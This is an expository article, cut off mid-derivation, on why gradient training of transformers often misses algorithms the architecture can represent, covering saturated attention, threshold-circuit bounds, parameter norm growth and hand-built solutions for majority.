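# Saturation and inductive bias in transformers: why training misses algorithms that the network can represent

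## What a transformer can represent and what training finds

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of symbols through a fixed stack of layers to produce an answer or a guess at the next symbol. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and essentially all large language models now use some version of it. What a given transformer computes depends on its parameters, the numbers inside its matrices. Theorists have written down parameters by hand that make quite small transformers solve counting, lookup and bracket-matching problems exactly. Engineers get parameters by training on examples, and on many such problems training finds parameters that work on short inputs but fail on longer ones, or that never work.

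*Expressivity* refers to what a transformer can compute with some setting of its parameters, whether or not training finds that setting. *Learnability* refers to what training on examples finds in practice.

### Inside the network

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens. In a chatbot these are mostly fragments of words, and in experiments on algorithmic tasks they are usually single bits, digits or letters. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers (512 in the original model). Each layer then has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

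In the attention block, three parameter matrices multiply the vector at each position $i$ to give a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

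Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that large ones would push the softmax into regions where it is nearly flat, which would stall training.

A head is one set of the three matrices, and the original model ran eight side by side. The smallest possible head has $d_k = 1$. If its query is 1 and the keys of three tokens are 2, 1 and 1, the scores are (2, 1, 1). Exponentiating the scores gives 7.389, 2.718 and 2.718, which add up to 12.825. Dividing by this sum gives weights of about 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. If the three values are 1, 0 and 1, the head outputs about 0.576 + 0.212 = 0.788.

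If the head is meant to copy the value with the highest score, which is 1, its output is off by about a fifth. Softmax gives every position with a finite score some weight, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. Theorists call attention computed with softmax *soft attention*. They often replace it with *hard attention*, which puts all its weight on a single position and here would return exactly 1, or with *saturated attention*, the limit that soft attention approaches as its scores grow. Language models add a causal mask, which sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity so that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

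The feed-forward block is a small two-step network, $\max(0, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$, and the layer adds the block's output to its input. This is enough for a good deal of exact arithmetic. For example, the larger of two numbers $x$ and $y$ is $x + \max(0, y - x)$.

Layer normalisation rescales a vector so that its entries have mean zero and a standard spread:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\text{var}(x) + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

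Training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The operation was meant to make training faster and steadier, but it also changes what the network can compute. With $\varepsilon = 0$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the vectors (3, 1) and (2.01, 1.99) both become (1, −1), so a difference of 0.02 comes out as large as a difference of 2. This matters because attention averages over tokens, and one token in a long input has little effect on the average. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer algorithms, cites a proof that changing one of $n$ tokens changes any output activation (a number in the vectors that the last layer produces) by at most order $1/n$ unless some step like this one can amplify the change. Real implementations all seem to set $\varepsilon$ above zero, which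 limits the amplification. At $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, the vector (2.0001, 1.9999) comes out as roughly (0.03, −0.03).

Without a mask or some signal of position, shuffling the input tokens leaves the answer unchanged. A *positional encoding* supplies that signal. The original model added sines and cosines of the position, $\sin(pos/10000^{2i/d})$ and $\cos(pos/10000^{2i/d})$, to each embedding. Vaswani and colleagues chose these over learned vectors partly because they might carry over to longer sequences than those in training. Later schemes often encode the distance between two positions instead of each one's absolute position. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that different tasks need different encodings for a trained network to work on longer inputs.

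### Four questions about one task

For any task and transformer design, four questions need separate answers, and quite a few apparent contradictions in the literature come from confusing them.

1. Do some parameters solve the task at one given input length?
2. Does one fixed setting of the parameters solve it at every length?
3. Does training find such a setting?
4. Does the setting that training does find keep working beyond the training lengths?

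It is easy to show that a transformer can solve a problem at a single input length, because a wide enough feed-forward block can compute any function of $m$ bits exactly. In principle, the network can store the answer to every input. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that a cap on length makes every language finite and so erases most of the distinctions between easy and hard problems.

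Covering every length is a much stronger requirement, and the head with scores (2, 1, 1) suggests why. Its top score leads by 1, which was too little even for three tokens. Yang and colleagues use soft attention to retrieve one stored bit from among $N$ positions. They scale the scores up until the top one leads by $\log(8N)$, which keeps the error below one quarter, so that the feed-forward block can round it away. That lead is about 3.2 for three positions and 9.0 for a thousand, so parameters built for a thousand positions are not guaranteed to work for a million. Strobl and colleagues treat such length-dependent parameters as a strong assumption, since training would have to produce a different transformer for each maximum length.

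Whether training finds a solution that the network can represent has to be tested by experiment. Parity, the task of deciding whether a bit string contains an odd number of ones, has an exact soft-attention solution, but Strobl and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed to learn it on strings of 2 to 50 bits. Lin and Barcelo (2025) list this mismatch between what transformers can represent and what they learn as one of two main limitations of the theory they survey in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*.

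The last of the four questions concerns *length generalisation*, which means answering correctly on inputs longer than any in training. A network can score 100% on held-out strings of the lengths it was trained on and still fail on longer ones. It has then learned a *heuristic*, which is right on most training inputs but wrong in general. A *robust solution* would be right on every valid input.

### Why a fixed number of layers matters

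A recurrent network, the older design for sequences, updates a memory vector once per token, so a thousand tokens take a thousand consecutive steps. A transformer connects all positions in parallel, and the number of rounds equals the number of layers, whatever the length of the input. The original translation model had six encoder layers. Vaswani and colleagues wanted this parallelism because it is fast, but it means that a naturally sequential procedure, such as following a chain of links or tracking a state that changes with each symbol, has to fit into those few rounds.

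Even combining things in pairs takes too long. Each round of pairing halves what is left, so a thousand items need ten rounds and a million need twenty. A solution with a constant number of layers has to use wide steps, in which one position gathers from all the others together. (A model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer, on a *scratchpad*, escapes the limit, because each written token buys another pass through the layers.)

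Complexity theorists already had a model of wide, shallow computation, the Boolean circuit, which is a network of logic gates leading from input bits to one output bit. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, and its size is the number of gates. Each circuit handles only one input length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each length $n$ and ask how depth and size grow with $n$.

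**AC0** is the class of problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size made of AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may take any number of inputs. Checking whether a string contains two ones in a row is in AC0. For four bits the circuit is

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_2 \wedge x_3) \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4)$$

and for $n$ bits it has $n-1$ AND gates feeding a single OR gate, so the depth is two at every length.

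**TC0** adds threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a set number of their inputs are 1. Deciding whether more than half the bits are ones (majority) then takes a single gate. Deciding whether the number of ones is odd (parity) takes more. For three bits, let $T_k$ be a gate that outputs 1 when at least $k$ bits are ones, and let the final gate output 1 when at least two of $T_1$, NOT $T_2$ and $T_3$ are 1. If the input has two ones, only $T_1$ of these three is 1, so the answer is "even". If it has three ones, $T_1$ and $T_3$ are 1, so the answer is "odd". The same pattern works for $n$ bits with $n$ gates in the first row. Theorems from the 1980s show that neither majority nor parity is in AC0.

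*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) collects the results that relate these classes to transformers. Encoders (transformers without a causal mask) that use hard attention on a single position can solve only problems in AC0. Encoders with soft attention can solve only problems in TC0, provided they calculate with a number of bits that grows like $\log n$, because a soft-attention layer computes weighted averages, and threshold circuits can do the necessary sums and divisions in constant depth. But with a fixed number of bits, the attention weights on a long enough input all round to zero, and soft-attention encoders can again solve only problems in AC0.

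### What the theorems leave open about training

Results of that kind are *upper bounds*. They show that transformers cannot solve tasks outside a certain class, but not that they can solve the tasks inside it, so "parity is in TC0" means only that this argument does not exclude parity. A *lower bound* shows that some transformer does solve the task, typically through a *hand construction*, in which someone writes the algorithm directly into the matrices. Yang and colleagues give recipes for doing so. But a construction is only one setting of the parameters, and its existence is no evidence that training comes near it.

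Training cannot find an algorithm that the network cannot represent. However, upper bounds on expressivity concern inputs of all lengths, so a network may still learn an excluded task up to length 50. A theory can also correctly predict failure but give the wrong explanation. Several theories predict that transformers fail at parity because no suitable parameters exist under the theories' assumptions. But Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers could not fit even their parity training data, which suggests that the obstacle is in the training process and not in what the architecture can represent.

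The share of parameter settings that compute a function does not settle whether training will find one of them, because training does not sample settings at random. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves that, for one family of transformers, the share that computes majority exactly at length $n$ is at least of order $1/(n \log n)$, a lower bound that shrinks slowly as $n$ grows. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) shows that a transformer with random parameters almost surely fails at parity once inputs are long enough. But the same is true of reporting the first bit, a trivial task that transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths.

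### How training picks a solution

Training starts from random parameters and a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. For a yes-or-no task the usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. This loss is about 0.11 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.69 at $p = 0.5$, a coin flip. *Gradient descent* repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step depends only on the slope at the current point, so if the loss is nearly flat there, an excellent solution elsewhere has no influence on where the parameters go.

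Gradient descent can also fail to stay near a solution with low loss. This can happen at a *sharp minimum*, where the loss is low but a small change to the parameters raises it steeply. Suppose the loss is $a w^2$ for a single parameter $w$, so the minimum is at zero. A step of size $\eta$ turns $w$ into $(1 - 2a\eta)w$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $a = 0.5$, each step multiplies $w$ by 0.99, so $w$ gradually approaches zero. With $a = 500$, the minimum is much sharper and each step multiplies $w$ by −9, so $w$ moves away from zero even if it starts nearby. Real training uses shrinking and adaptive steps, so this example is only a rough picture of it.

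The training data do not determine which function a network learns either. Infinitely many functions agree on every string of up to 20 bits but differ on longer ones. Which of them a trained network computes depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of its architecture and training to favor some solutions over others that fit the same data. Positional encoding, initial parameters and step size all contribute to this bias.

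Researchers have studied this most closely on a handful of tasks. Majority and parity, defined above, look almost alike on paper but give very different results in training. In maximum, the network returns the largest item in a list, and in sorting it puts the whole list in order. In position lookup, it returns the item at a given place in a list. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state with each symbol, and the network must report its final state. In graph connectivity, the network receives a set of links between points and determines whether a path joins two of them. In addition and multiplication, it works with long numbers, and one wrong carry makes the result wrong.

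## Saturation: how training sharpens attention

With scores (2, 1, 1), a softmax head gives the highest-scoring position a weight of only 0.576. Scaling up the scores increases that weight. The table shows the results of multiplying these scores by 5 and by 10, and of doing the same with (2, 2, 1), where two positions tie for first place.

| Multiplier | Weights from (2, 1, 1) | Weights from (2, 2, 1) |
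|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 |
| 5 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | 0.498, 0.498, 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.9999, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 0.49999, 0.49999, 0.00002 |
| limit | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

Multiplying the scores also multiplies the gaps between them, and a position whose score is $\Delta$ below the highest gets $e^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the top position. As the multiplier grows, the weight of a single top position therefore approaches 1, as in hard attention, while positions exactly tied for the highest score share the weight equally. With scores (2, 1.9, 1), a multiplier of 10 gives the top two positions weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, but a multiplier of 100 gives the first position 0.9999.

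### The saturated network

Saturating a whole network means scaling up all of its parameters together. If $f(x; \theta)$ is the output on input $x$ with parameters $\theta$, the saturated network is

$$sf(x; \theta) = \lim_{c \to \infty} f(x; c\theta)$$

wherever this limit exists. A score is a query times a key, and each of these is a matrix times an embedding that training also sets. Without layer normalisation in between, multiplying every parameter by $c$ therefore multiplies the first layer's scores by $c^4$, so $c = 1.5$ is enough for the fivefold scaling in the table. The limit also turns a sigmoid, the smooth function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, into a step that jumps from 0 to 1.

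The idea comes from work on recurrent networks. In 1992 Siegelmann and Sontag proved that even a simple recurrent network can simulate any computer program if its numbers have unlimited precision and it can keep running after the input ends. Networks in practice meet neither condition. In *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, Merrill (2019) used the large-parameter limit to rule out solutions that store a whole memory in the distant decimals of one number. In this limit, each unit of a simple recurrent network can only be −1 or 1, so $k$ units have at most $2^k$ states and the network is a finite automaton. The LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory cell that it updates by addition, can still count, because it can raise or lower that cell by one at each symbol.

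Merrill also proved that, in the limit, attention returns the average of the values at all positions that tie for the highest score, which generalizes the table's last row. These networks were originally called "asymptotic", but Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) renamed them "saturated" in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, partly to avoid confusion with asymptotic notation. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) later proved in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* that saturated transformers can do more than those with hard attention but, with floating-point values, remain within TC0.

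### Parameter growth during training

In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) gave evidence that parameters grow during training, so the limit may be relevant to real networks. They took 104 checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) from the original training run of T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters, and computed the norm of the encoder's parameters, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The norm grew in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, with a nearly perfect fit ($r^2 = 1.00$). The norms of later layers generally grew faster than those of earlier ones, but all followed the same $\sqrt{t}$ curve. Parameter norms also grew in the 38-million-parameter language models that the team trained itself.

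They then proved in Proposition 1 that the network converges to its saturated version if its parameters approach $c(t)\,\theta'$, where $c(t)$ grows without bound and $\theta'$ is a fixed vector with no zero entries. The proof substitutes this assumption into the definition of saturation, so the result depends entirely on the assumption. The assumption requires *uniform growth*, meaning that every parameter grows at the same rate up to a constant factor, so that the direction of the parameter vector converges. The network also converges separately on each input, so at any point in training it may still be far from the limit on some longer inputs or inputs with nearly tied scores.

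The evidence for a settled direction was that each T5 checkpoint soon had a cosine similarity near 1 with the one before it. (Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.) This is weaker than it looks, and the reason is in the study's own explanation of the growth. If rescaling the parameters barely changes the output, the loss is nearly flat along the parameter vector, and each training step $\delta_t$ is nearly at right angles to that vector. By Pythagoras,

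$$\|\theta_{t+1}\|^2 = \|\theta_t\|^2 + \|\delta_t\|^2$$

and steps of constant length $s$ give a norm of about $s\sqrt{t}$. T5 fitted this account fairly well. The cosine similarity between its steps and its parameters peaked at about 0.15 and then fell towards zero, while the step length grew only slightly.

But a random walk in many dimensions satisfies the same equation, and its direction never converges. Its positions at steps $t$ and $2t$ have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, however large $t$ is. Neighbouring snapshots taken at even intervals still become more alike, because each interval is a smaller fraction of the time elapsed. Comparing T5 at steps $t$ and $2t$ would test the proposition's assumption better than comparing neighbouring snapshots.

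### How saturated the trained models were

Merrill and colleagues also measured saturation directly, without relying on the proposition. They multiplied all the parameters of each pretrained model by 1,000, ran the original and scaled models on 100 sentences, and computed the cosine similarity between their internal vectors at each layer. In the last layer, the similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet, another 2019 language model. For RoBERTa it was 0.65, although the layer before it reached 0.94. Networks with random parameters scored about 0, except for T5, so training does not account for all of T5's similarity. The team's own small models reached 1.00 after training.

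In those small models, scaling by a large constant barely changed the direction of the internal vectors, so the team could use the scaled version as a stand-in and count how many positions each head attended to. The counts formed two clusters. Heads in the first attended to a single position. Heads in the second averaged over every position the causal mask left visible, and their counts were around 41, roughly the average number visible in a sequence of 83 tokens. A few heads in the better-performing models fell in between.

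All these models are from 2018 to 2020. The study shows that ordinary training could bring a transformer close to saturated attention, and that both behaviours in the table occur in real models.

### When the gradient vanishes

Engineers also use "saturated" for a softmax so sharp that almost no gradient passes through it. This is the problem that led Vaswani and colleagues to divide scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If $p$ is the vector of weights, the derivatives of the weights with respect to the scores form the matrix

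$$J = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

The diagonal entry for the top position is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now that position's weight. For scores (2, 1, 1) it is about 0.244. It falls to 0.013 when the scores are five times larger and to 0.0001 when they are ten times larger. At ten times, a small change in the top score moves its weight about 2,700 times less than it did with the original scores. The gradient passes through this matrix to reach the query and key parameters, so they almost stop learning. This does no harm if the head has picked the right position, but a head that has picked the wrong one gets very little gradient to correct it.

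Tied heads do not have this problem. For the scores (20, 20, 10), the weights are within 0.0001 of their limit, yet $p(1-p)$ for each of the tied positions is 0.25, the largest value it can take. A head can be very close to the saturated network and still have a strong gradient. Ties are also fragile, since any update that favours one of the two scores breaks the tie.

Yoshihara (2026), in *Different Layers, Different Manifolds*, traced a training failure to this mechanism. The experiments trained GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, using an optimiser that constrains weight matrices. One constraint makes a matrix's columns perpendicular and of length one, which fixes its singular values (the factors by which it can stretch a vector) at 1. A looser constraint keeps the columns perpendicular but lets them grow. With the looser constraint on the attention matrices,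 the largest singular value exploded and both runs became unstable. With it on the feed-forward blocks only, the matrices also grew but training stayed stable.

Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so scaling up the query and key matrices makes the scores larger. If the top score leads the others by at least $\Delta$ on an input with $T$ positions, all the other weights add up to at most $(T-1)e^{-\Delta}$, and the softmax gradient shrinks with them. A feed-forward block has no softmax over positions. Yoshihara did not measure the scores or the attention weights, so the link from large matrices to a vanishing gradient is an inference.

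### Softmax drifts towards a single position

Norm growth sharpens attention as a side effect of parameters getting larger. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, found a more direct cause in the way that the values and the scores train together. (Low entropy here means that most of the weight is on a few positions.)

Their model is a single head reduced to its core: a matrix $V$ of values, a vector $a$ of scores, and the output $V\,\text{softmax}(a)$. Training moves both $V$ and $a$ to make the output agree with a fixed target direction, using the logistic loss, which is the $-\log p$ loss for yes-or-no tasks. Let $u_i$ be how far the value at position $i$ points in the target direction, and $s_i$ the weight on that position. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the two change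 at rates

$$\dot{u}_i \propto s_i, \qquad \dot{a}_i \propto s_i\,(u_i - \bar{u}), \qquad \bar{u} = \sum_j s_j u_j$$

Training raises the attention score of a position whose value is better than the weighted average, and it improves a position's value faster when that position has more weight. Suppose two positions have equal weights of 0.5 and values $u = (0.2, 0)$. The average is 0.1, so the first score rises and the second falls at the same rate. The first position now has more weight, so its value grows faster and the gap widens further.

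Varre and colleagues proved that, when the weights start equal and the values $u_i$ all differ, the weights converge to 1 on the position that started with the best value and 0 on the rest. The task doesn't require this, since equal weights on identical values would produce the same output. The preference for one position is therefore an inductive bias of softmax under gradient descent. The drift is slow, and the proof only guarantees that the other weights shrink roughly like $1/\log t$, but it never stops because the logistic loss is always above zero and a larger output always lowers it. With squared error the loss can reach zero, so the drift stops partway and attention generally does not collapse onto a single position.

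Sigmoid attention passes each score through its own sigmoid, so one position can gain weight without another losing it, and the term $u_i - \bar{u}$ disappears. In the team's simulations, it did not polarise. They also compared two released 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax and one with sigmoid attention, matched in hyperparameters and compute. On random samples of text, the softmax model's heads put a clearly larger share of their total weight on the top position. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it is much closer to practice than the theorem, which assumes a head with a fixed target and no other layers.

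The drift can make a network less robust. Varre and colleagues used a task in which every input token revealed the correct class by itself, so any pattern of attention could solve it. They then tried to flip the answer by changing a single token. This often worked on a softmax transformer with one layer and one head, which had come to rely on a few tokens, but the effect weakened as they added heads and layers.

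In the value-softmax model, equal attention weights do not stay equal, which is in some tension with the averaging heads in the small language models of 2020. But averaging is never necessary in that model, because attending to one good position is enough. A task that depends on counting penalises a head for dropping positions, and experiments on such tasks are needed to determine whether that penalty is enough to keep the weights equal.

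### Attention learns after the output layer

The values also affect how the scores train. If every position has the same value, the head's output doesn't depend on the attention weights, so the gradient on the scores is zero. The head can therefore learn where to attend only once the rest of the network produces different values at different positions.

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) worked this out in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* for a very simple task, deciding whether a string of any length contains a particular symbol $s$ that the learner does not know in advance. The alphabet has $d$ symbols, and their transformer has one head, with one attention score and one output weight for each symbol. A good solution gives $s$ an output weight of 2 and every other symbol a weight of 0, and it gives $s$ an attention score that exceeds the others by $\ln(4d/\varepsilon^2)$,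 which keeps the average loss below $\varepsilon$. For 50 symbols and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this lead is about 9.9, so the attention is very sharp.

When they trained both layers together, the output weights separated first. With 50 symbols, the attention weights began to move only at about step 31 and were nearly saturated by step 127. They then proved that the order of training matters. Starting from uniform attention, taking one gradient step on the scores and then doing any amount of training on the output layer fails for at least one choice of $s$. Training only the scores or only the output weights also fails. Taking one step on the output layer, then one large step on the scores, and then training the output layer further succeeds for every $s$.

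They tried these schedules on six tasks, with 50 random starts each. The results on the symbol task were:

| Training schedule | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both layers together | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 0.50 |
| Output layer only | 0.86 |
| One attention step, then output layer | 0.76 |
| One output step, one attention step, then output layer | 1.00 |

The schedule in the last row matched joint training on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, which used four heads to decide whether a string contains both of two unknown symbols, the schedule reached 0.93, about the same as training attention alone (0.94), while joint training reached 0.99. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads and random output weights, some head may already favour one of the right symbols at the start, so its scores have a useful gradient from the first step. If so, the order of training matters most in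 small networks, which theorists usually study.

Together with the vanishing gradient, this suggests a way for training to fail. Early in training, the output layer provides little useful signal for adjusting the attention scores. If the scores are already large by then, for instance because the initial parameters are large, the head is stuck with a sharp attention pattern that is more or less random.

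### Weight decay and normalised queries and keys

Most language models train with *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. Merrill and colleagues tested it on small transformers in their 2020 study of norm growth and found that strong decay stopped the growth, while the common setting of 0.01 did not. Those runs lasted only one pass through a small corpus, though, which is too short to settle the matter. Suppose that each step has length $s$, is at right angles to the parameters, and comes with a shrinkage by a fraction $\lambda$. The norm then levels off where the two effects balance, at about

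$$\|\theta\| \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

and takes on the order of $1/(2\lambda)$ steps to get there. In AdamW, a standard optimiser, $\lambda$ is the step size times the decay setting. With a step size of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, $\lambda$ is 0.00001, and the norm needs about 50,000 steps to level off. A decay of 0.1 shortens this to about 5,000. In a long run with weight decay, then, the parameters probably do not grow forever, and Proposition 1 does not apply as stated. Shrinking step sizes have a similar effect. The survey *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), also by Merrill, points out that if the step size decays exponentially, the norm converges even without weight decay.

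Attention can still be sharp when the norm is bounded. Finite parameters can easily produce a lead of 10, which is enough to put 0.9999 of the attention weight on one of three positions. But weight decay removes the guarantee that attention keeps getting sharper, so we can no longer expect longer training alone to eventually bring the network close enough to its limit on inputs of any length.

Some recent language models also rescale each query and key to a fixed length before taking the dot product, which changes the picture more. The score becomes $g$ times the cosine of the angle between query and key, where $g$ is a gain, so it always lies between $-g$ and $g$. However large the query and key matrices grow, the top weight among $n$ positions cannot exceed

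$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-2g}}$$

For three positions and $g = 1$ this is 0.787. If $g$ is a fixed constant, scaling up all the parameters does not increase the scores by lengthening the queries and keys, so taking $c$ to infinity no longer turns soft attention into saturated attention. If $g$ is learned, saturation is possible again, but it depends on whether $g$ grows, not on the norm of the whole network. Bounding the scores also causes dispersion, meaning that each weight falls towards zero as inputs get longer.

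None of the models that Merrill and colleagues examined in 2020 normalised queries and keys in this way, so their measurements provide little evidence about models that do. Yoshihara's experiments are more relevant, since fixing the singular values of the attention matrices also limits how large scores can get. GPT-2 small reached a validation loss of 3.386 with no constraint, 3.368 with the singular values fixed in both the attention and feed-forward matrices, and 3.354 with them fixed only in the attention matrices and a looser constraint on the feed-forward matrices. Each setting used only one random seed, so these small differences may not be reproducible. But the results suggest that a language model can do without unlimited growth in its attention matrices.

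### The conjecture about saturated capacity

In 2020, Merrill, Weiss and colleagues conjectured that the tasks a recurrent network can learn by gradient descent are roughly those its saturated version can solve. Norm growth later provided a possible explanation. If training moves a network towards saturation, solutions that still work in the saturated limit should be stable, while solutions that depend on finely balanced intermediate values should not last.

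Merrill first tested counting, using a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), each with two hidden units. The networks were trained on strings made of $n$ copies of *a*, then $n$ copies of *b*, then a *c*, with $n$ from 5 to 1,000, and tested on $n$ from 2,000 to 2,200. Predicting the *c* requires counting. Only the LSTM can count without bound in the saturated limit, but all three networks learned the task, with accuracies of 99.9% or 100%. When Merrill added a little random noise to the networks' memory during training, the LSTM stayed at 99.9%, while the simple recurrent network fell to 49.9% and the GRU to 53.9%. The limit therefore predicted which solutions could tolerate noise, but not what the networks could learn.

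Merrill, Weiss and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they trained recurrent networks on strings of up to 64 letters to decide whether the numbers of *a*s and *b*s differed by less than five. One design, a single-layer QRNN (a recurrent network that looks at a short window of recent symbols) with a simple output layer, cannot solve this task in the limit. In the published run it failed even at length 64, because the code mistakenly used a weaker version of the network. In the corrected run it scored 100% at length 64, like the three networks that can solve the task in the limit, but fell behind them on longer strings. A network with limited memory can do well on short strings because the difference between the counts seldom gets large. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that saturated capacity predicts length generalisation better than it predicts accuracy on the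 lengths seen in training.

For transformers, the conjecture consists of two claims, either of which could be false on its own. The first is that training does not reliably learn tasks that saturated transformers cannot solve. The second is that training does learn the tasks they can solve. The 2020 study of norm growth cites experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues in which transformers learned tasks that need counting but struggled to match nested brackets of two kinds. The counting results fit the conjecture, since a saturated head can average over tied positions. The bracket results are harder to interpret, because matching nested brackets is in TC0, so the upper bound on saturated transformers does not rule it out. If some saturated transformer can solve the bracket task, the poor results on it are evidence against the second claim.

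## Majority: a task that saturated attention solves and training learns

Whether a bit string has more ones than zeros depends only on how many ones it contains, so a single attention head can solve majority by averaging. Take the string 1011001, which has four ones and three zeros. If the query and key matrices contain only zeros, every score is 0 and softmax gives each of the seven positions a weight of 1/7. If the value is (1, 0) at a one and (0, 1) at a zero, the head outputs

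$$\tfrac{1}{7}\,(4, 3) \approx (0.571, 0.429)$$

which are the fractions of ones and zeros. The network then subtracts the fraction of zeros from the fraction of ones and checks the sign. Here the difference is 1/7, so the answer is yes. If the last bit changes to 0, the difference becomes −1/7 and the answer is no.

Merrill and colleagues gave this construction in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, simplifying one that Pérez and co-authors published in 2019. It needs only standard parts. The head's output becomes the pair (difference, 0), layer normalisation rescales the pair without changing which entry is larger, and a linear classifier compares the two. The parameters don't depend on the length $n$, so the same ones work at every length, as long as the arithmetic is precise enough to distinguish a difference of $1/n$ from zero.

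The construction doesn't need saturation either, because softmax gives tied scores equal weights however small the parameters are. Soft and saturated attention therefore agree exactly on this head.

### Why hard attention cannot count

When several positions tie for the highest score, a hard-attention head returns the value at the leftmost one. If all scores tie, it returns 1 on both 1011001 and 1000000, although only the first string has a majority of 1s. With more heads and layers, the network can gather more bits, but never enough to compute majority. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) proves that every problem such a network can solve is in AC0, which does not contain majority.

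The proof bounds the information each position can hold. Hao and colleagues rewrite the network so that every position stores a record of all the information it has received. At the start, the record holds the position's symbol, its place and the input length $n$, and each layer adds one more record per head. For a million-bit input and a single head, the record has 42 bits at the start and 84 after one layer. With a fixed number of layers and heads, it has $O(\log n)$ bits.

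A circuit can compute any function of $c \log_2 n$ bits with three levels of gates by encoding its truth table, which has only $n^c$ rows. Further AND, OR and NOT gates compare the scores in pairs, find the leftmost position with the highest score, and copy its record. Each layer therefore adds a fixed number of levels, and the whole circuit has constant depth and polynomial size. The theorem allows any function for computing scores and for processing each position, so a more powerful feed-forward block would not let hard attention compute majority.

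The bit-counting argument fails when a head averages over tied positions. A thousand positions have about $10^{301}$ subsets, and the head could in principle return a different value for each one, which is too many values to encode in a short record. Averaging heads can also do everything that hard attention can. If the network subtracts a tiny amount $j/N$ from the score of position $j$, the ties disappear and the head selects the leftmost of the positions that had tied for the highest score.

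### The TC0 bound for saturated attention

Merrill and colleagues then studied the limits of this extra power. They assumed that all numbers are *floats*, here meaning fractions whose denominators are powers of two, and that the functions inside the network are *size-preserving*, meaning that the number of bits in the output is at most a constant multiple of the number in the input.

Under these assumptions, every vector in the network again fits into $O(\log n)$ bits at every layer, even though a head may average over any subset of positions. Floats have power-of-two denominators, so the denominator of a sum is at most the largest denominator among its terms, as in 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. Adding $n$ floats therefore doesn't lengthen the denominator and adds only about $\log n$ bits to the numerator.

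A circuit can simulate a saturated head. It needs only AND, OR and NOT gates to compute the scores from truth tables, find the highest, and set the value to zero at every position with a lower score. Threshold gates can then add up the remaining values, count the positions tied for the highest score, and divide the sum by the count, each in constant depth. So saturated transformers over floats solve only problems in TC0, and some of the problems they solve, such as majority, lie outside AC0.

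Merrill and colleagues allowed the circuits for different input lengths to be unrelated. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) proves the same bound for uniform families, in which a single procedure generates the circuit for every length. The size argument does not work for softmax, because an exponential can have far more bits than its input, so the TC0 bound for softmax assumes limited precision.

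### What changes with rational numbers

The bound depends heavily on using floats. Merrill and colleagues also proved that if the numbers can be any fractions instead, a one-layer saturated transformer with size-preserving functions can recognise every language, including languages that no computer program can decide.

The trick is to give each position its own prime number. The embedding at position $i$ is 1 divided by the $i$-th prime if the bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. On 1011001 the ones are at positions 1, 3, 4 and 7, so a uniform head adds

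$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{7} + \tfrac{1}{17} = \tfrac{1073}{1190}$$

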